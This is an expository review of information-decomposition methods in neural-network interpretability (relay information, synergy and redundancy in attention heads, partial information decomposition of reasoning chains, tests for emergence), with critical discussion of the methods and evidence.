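Researchers can avoid the question of time by asking which units carry the answer from a network's input to its output. Hintze and Adami (2023), in *Detecting Information Relays in Deep Neural Networks*, trained a network with 20 hidden units to recognise handwritten digits. They divided the hidden units into a set R and the remaining units, and defined the relay information of R as the information that the correct digit, the network's answer and R all share, given the states of the remaining units. Because the hidden layer determines the answer, this simplifies to

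relay information of R = I(digit; answer | remaining units).

The relay information of a set of units R is the part of the link between digit and answer that remains unexplained once every unit outside R is known. If two units hold the same bit of the answer, each has a relay information of 0, because the other accounts for the link, while the pair has 1 bit. If the answer is instead the exclusive-or of two units that are each random on their own, each unit has a relay information of 1 bit, and so does the pair. Adding up the values for single units therefore leaves out redundant information and can count synergistic information more than once.

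Twenty units form more than a million possible sets. Hintze and Adami began with all 20 and repeatedly removed the unit whose removal lowered the relay information least, which takes 210 calculations. The search took about 30 seconds, compared with 24 hours for testing every set, and fewer than 0.9% of the sets carried more information than the ones it chose. The search can go wrong when units are redundant. If three units hold the same information as two others, removing any one of the five loses no information, so the search has no basis for choosing between the two groups.

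To check the method, they built a second network from ten small ones, each trained to recognise a single digit with two hidden units. The search correctly identified the two units for each digit. In the ordinary network, information about each digit was spread over many units, and the network could often do without units that carried a lot of it.

Hintze and Adami then set groups of units to zero and measured the loss of accuracy. The choice of value matters because fixing a unit at 1 does nothing if its output is always 1, while fixing it at −1 could greatly reduce accuracy. In a regression that also included group size, relay information explained at least 75% of the variation in the loss of accuracy in the composite network and at least 45% in the ordinary one. This is good evidence that relay information predicts the effect of an intervention, although the evidence was weaker in the ordinary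 network. The test also covered only one small hidden layer, with each unit's activity reduced to two states.

### Synergy in networks that learn several tasks

Training can change how much of a network's information is redundant. Proca, Rosas and colleagues studied this in 2024 in networks that solve several tasks. As Riedl and Rosas summarise the findings in *Claims of emergence in AI should be grounded in information decomposition*, synergy increases as networks learn more varied tasks, and tasks that require combining inputs depend on synergistic neurons.

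They also list dropout, a training method that silences random units, as a cause of redundancy. If each unit has a 50% chance of being silent, a bit that two units supply only together is available in a quarter of training steps, while a bit that each supplies by itself is available in three quarters. Dropout therefore favors redundant storage, even if a synergistic arrangement would use fewer units. So a network's synergy depends on how it was trained as well as on what its tasks require.

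### A synergistic core in language models

In January 2026, Urbina-Rodriguez, Fountas and colleagues looked for a counterpart of the human synergistic core in large language models. *A Brain-like Synergistic Core in LLMs Drives Behaviour and Learning* covers models from the Gemma, Llama, Qwen and DeepSeek families. The researchers gave each model 60 prompts, from correcting a sentence to writing a story, and had it generate 100 tokens for each. At every token, each attention head outputs a list of numbers, which they reduced to its length, the square root of the sum of the squared numbers. In the DeepSeek model, they used experts instead of heads. Experts are alternative subnetworks, and the model uses only a few of them for each token.

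Each head then had a time series of 100 numbers per prompt, one for each generated token. For every pair of heads, the researchers calculated persistent redundancy and persistent synergy, the two ΦID parts that Luppi and colleagues had used for the human brain. They averaged each head's values over all its partners, ranked the heads by synergy and by redundancy, and subtracted one rank from the other.

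Heads in the middle layers ranked as the most synergistic, and heads in the early and late layers as the most redundant. The pattern appeared in every model family and among DeepSeek's experts. Published training snapshots of Pythia-1B showed that the pattern was absent at the start and emerged gradually. As in the human brain, the synergistic connections formed a network with short paths between heads, while the redundant ones formed separate clusters.

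The researchers then intervened on the models in four ways.

| Intervention | Synergistic heads | Comparison | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Removing heads one after another | Most synergistic first | Random order | The model's predictions changed more |
| Adding noise to the weights | Top 25% | Random or most redundant heads | Accuracy on mathematics problems fell most; noise in redundant heads did the least damage |
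| Further training on worked solutions (supervised) | Top 50% | Random or most redundant half | No significant difference |
| Further training by reward for correct answers (reinforcement learning) | Top 50% | Random or most redundant half | Higher accuracy, with Hedges' g of about 1.4 against random heads and 5.0 against redundant ones |

Hedges' g is the difference between two averages divided by the typical spread within each group, which here is the variation among five training runs. A value of 5.0 therefore means that the difference was very consistent across runs, but it does not measure how many more problems the model solved. The reinforcement learning used Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, a small model specialised in mathematics. The researchers explain the contrast between the two kinds of training by citing earlier evidence that supervised training encourages memorisation and reinforcement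 learning encourages generalisation. But the two experiments used different training data, which may also have contributed.

### What the interventions leave open

The interventions show that the ranking separates more important heads from less important ones. They do not show that synergy is the reason, because the ranking also separates the middle layers from the early and late ones. Random heads come from all depths, and redundant heads come mostly from the early and late layers. The paper describes no comparison between heads at the same depth, so any property that makes the middle layers important or easy to improve would give the same results.

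Earlier research does not settle what to expect from depth alone. Urbina-Rodriguez and colleagues cite some studies in which removing middle layers did little harm to models, and others in which those layers were vital for handling unfamiliar inputs. They suggest that middle layers seem dispensable only when the test tasks are too simple to need integration. Yet they used the 60 prompts for their own removal test, in which synergistic heads mattered more. Many of those prompts are simple questions, such as the price of 12 pencils. Comparing the most and least synergistic heads within each layer, or training the middle half of the layers regardless of synergy, would better separate the effect of synergy from that of depth.

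Reducing a head's output to its length also discards the output's direction, and with it most of what the head does. Suppose a head writes one vector into the residual stream for "Paris" and another of equal length, in a different direction, for "London". The length is constant, so the head's measured entropy, storage, transfer and synergy are all 0, although it may be supplying the answer.

The length of a head's output can also vary for reasons unrelated to content. The output is a weighted average of vectors from the tokens the head attends to. If a head spreads its attention evenly over n tokens whose vectors have length 1 and point in unrelated directions, the average has length 1/√n, which is ½ for four tokens and 0.1 for a hundred. Two heads that attend evenly to all the preceding text would both produce shorter outputs as the reply grows, so they would look redundant whatever information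 they carried. The researchers acknowledge that the length is a simplification. They also measured it before applying the head's output weights, which determine how strongly the result enters the residual stream.

It is also unclear which redundancy function the study used. The paper's methods give the formula for I_min, Williams and Beer's function, but Riedl and Rosas write that the study used minimum mutual information, the shortcut used for the map of the human brain. Rosas is an author of both papers. The two functions can give very different results. For the three-outcome target that Williams and Beer used to explain I_min, the shortcut gives 0.667 bits of synergy, twice as much as I_min. The ranking of heads might stay the same under either function, but that needs checking.

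If the study did use the shortcut, then, as with that map, a signal can score high for synergy just because its own past predicts it. Middle-layer heads could therefore rank high because their output lengths change slowly and have little to do with those of other heads. The pattern emerges during training in Pythia-1B, so the architecture alone can't explain it, but training could also have changed how smoothly the lengths vary at each depth. A test with surrogate data would separate the two explanations, but the paper doesn't report one.

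### Decomposing written reasoning

Partial information decomposition (PID) can also be applied to the text a model writes. Reasoning models produce a long chain of steps before they answer, and many steps repeat earlier ones. Halder, Zhang and Dutta (2026), in *Interpreting Reasoning of Large Language Models via Partial Information Decomposition*, treat the current step and all the preceding steps as two sources of information about the final answer. They score a step by its redundant information minus a constant (at least 1) times the larger of its unique and synergistic information. They classify a step as repetitive if its score is positive.

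For example, suppose a model calculates 3x, then 2y, then 3x + 2y. The first two steps are mostly synergistic, since neither gives the answer without the other. The third contains the answer and so adds unique information. A fourth step that rechecked the sum would provide only redundant information.

Estimating these quantities requires many versions of the same reasoning. Halder and colleagues asked another language model to rewrite each problem and its solution up to 50 times with different numbers but the same steps. They converted the text to vectors with a sentence encoder and grouped the vectors into ten clusters each for the preceding steps, the current step and the answer. Then they calculated the parts of the information with BROJA.

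They tested the score on a benchmark in which annotators had marked redundant steps. It classified only 61.91% of steps correctly, but this was better than a measure of textual similarity (51.60%) and a measure based on ordinary information gain (48.38%).

They also counted the repetitive steps in each chain and compared the count with the chain's length. The rank correlations for three models were 0.95, 0.91 and 0.73 on school mathematics problems, and 0.89, 0.75 and 0.82 on harder competition problems. These correlations are less impressive given that a longer chain usually has more steps, and so more chances for a step to count as repetitive. They also averaged over groups of chains with similar lengths, which removes much of the variation between individual chains.

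In a last experiment, they trained a smaller model on chains with different average counts. The more repetitive the training examples, the more tokens the model used (a correlation of 0.98), while its accuracy stayed in a similar range. Choosing the shorter chain for each problem might have had much the same effect.

The sample is also small for the number of clusters. Ten clusters for a step and ten for the answer make 100 combinations, and 50 versions can cover at most half of them. By the standard formula for the bias, a step unrelated to the answer would appear to share about 0.81 nats (1.2 bits) with it, out of a maximum of 3.3 bits for ten clusters. Halder and colleagues used 1,000 versions for their worked examples, which makes this error about 20 times smaller, but not for the large comparisons. Another model wrote the versions, so the statistics describe the structure of the text,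 not the activity of the network that first produced it.

### Judging claims of emergence

Researchers often describe a network, or a group of AI agents, as more than the sum of its parts without saying how they would test the claim. Riedl and Rosas proposed in October 2026 that a system's behaviour is emergent only if the system carries synergistic information about outcomes that matter for its task. They describe three tests.

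- Pairs of parts have positive synergy about their joint future.
- A property of the whole system gives unique information about the future that the parts do not give individually.
- A property V of the whole predicts its own future better than the parts do when their contributions are added together.

The last test is the easiest to apply, because it needs no redundancy function. For n parts X₁ to Xₙ and a delay of ℓ steps, the score is

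Ψ = I(Vₜ; Vₜ₊ℓ) − Σₖ I(Xₖ,ₜ; Vₜ₊ℓ).

When two bits change at random but their exclusive-or, V, stays the same, V provides 1 bit of information about its own future and neither bit alone provides any, so Ψ is 1 bit. When three units always agree and flip together 10% of the time, their shared value V provides 0.531 bits about its own future, but so does each unit. Ψ subtracts this redundant information three times, which gives 0.531 − 3 × 0.531, or −1.06 bits. Riedl and Rosas therefore warn that a negative Ψ is inconclusive, since redundancy can hide synergy elsewhere in the system.

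The criterion makes claims of emergence testable, but it is easy to meet. Even the inputs of a single AND gate have synergy about its output. The amount depends on how synergy is defined, with the method that Riedl and Rosas work through in an appendix giving 0.31 bits and the common shortcut giving 0.50. Any network that combines its inputs will probably meet the criterion, so it is more useful to ask how much synergy the network has, what that synergy is about, and whether the network's performance depends on it.

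In one experiment, ten language-model agents each proposed a number, and the sum had to match a hidden target. The group learned only whether its total was too high or too low. Pairwise synergy and Ψ were both above zero, but neither synergy nor redundancy predicted success by itself. Groups did better when they had both synergy and redundancy, which fits the idea that the agents needed a shared goal as well as different roles.

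Riedl and Rosas also say that a study should report several things, including its redundancy function, a second function for comparison, the timescale, and a null model that shows how much synergy the method finds when the parts do not interact. They say the method should first recover the known answers for simple cases such as copying and exclusive-or. The synergistic-core study is incomplete by these standards, and they write in their table of recommendations that ranking heads by pairwise synergy "needs null". They nevertheless present the study as evidence that the core is causally necessary for tasks that demand integration. Its interventions do not establish this, because the noise and training experiments used only mathematics problems and included no task that needs little integration.

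The proposal also makes testable predictions. Some networks memorise their training examples and only much later, suddenly, begin to handle new ones, which researchers call grokking. Riedl and Rosas predict that the balance in the network's hidden units will shift from redundancy to synergy during this sudden improvement. A gradual shift that follows accuracy on the training examples would count against the prediction.

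### What the measures add to ablation and circuit analysis

Researchers usually try to explain a trained network with ablation and with circuit analysis, which traces the group of components behind one behaviour. Both require choosing which components to disturb. A model with 1,000 attention heads has 499,500 pairs, and disabling each pair would take a separate experiment, but one set of recordings is enough to calculate synergy and redundancy for all of them. Disabling only one head of a redundant pair could be misleading, because the other may take over, and synergistic pairs are the ones to study together.

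It is not known whether the measures choose pairs of heads well. A direct test would disable the two heads in each pair separately and then together, and check whether the joint effect differs most from the sum of the separate effects in the pairs that the measures pick out. Urbina-Rodriguez and colleagues had the pairwise values but averaged them into one rank per head before intervening. Hintze and Adami came closer, because they measured the damage from disabling whole groups of units. However, a search that disabled units one at a time and always kept the most useful ones would take as many steps as theirs and measure the damage directly.

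Relay information has an advantage over ablation because it describes the network in its normal state. If relay information is high but ablation has no effect, other units may be compensating for the loss. In the reverse case, ablation may be causing damage beyond the loss of the unit's own role.

Circuit analysis can identify the operation a head performs, such as finding an earlier occurrence of the current word and copying what followed it. None of the studies of synergy has produced such a description. Urbina-Rodriguez and colleagues suggest using local values to find the tokens at which heads combine information, which would give circuit analysis a place to start, but they calculated only averages.

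Existing circuit research could also test the measures. According to Riedl and Rosas, Prakash and colleagues found that language models keep separate records of what each character in a story believes, and use dedicated heads to combine them only when one character's beliefs depend on another's. Riedl and Rosas predict that stories with such dependent beliefs will raise synergy in the core and leave the outer layers unchanged. Because interventions have already shown what those heads do, comparing their synergy scores with those of other heads in the same layers could show whether a high score marks a head that combines information.
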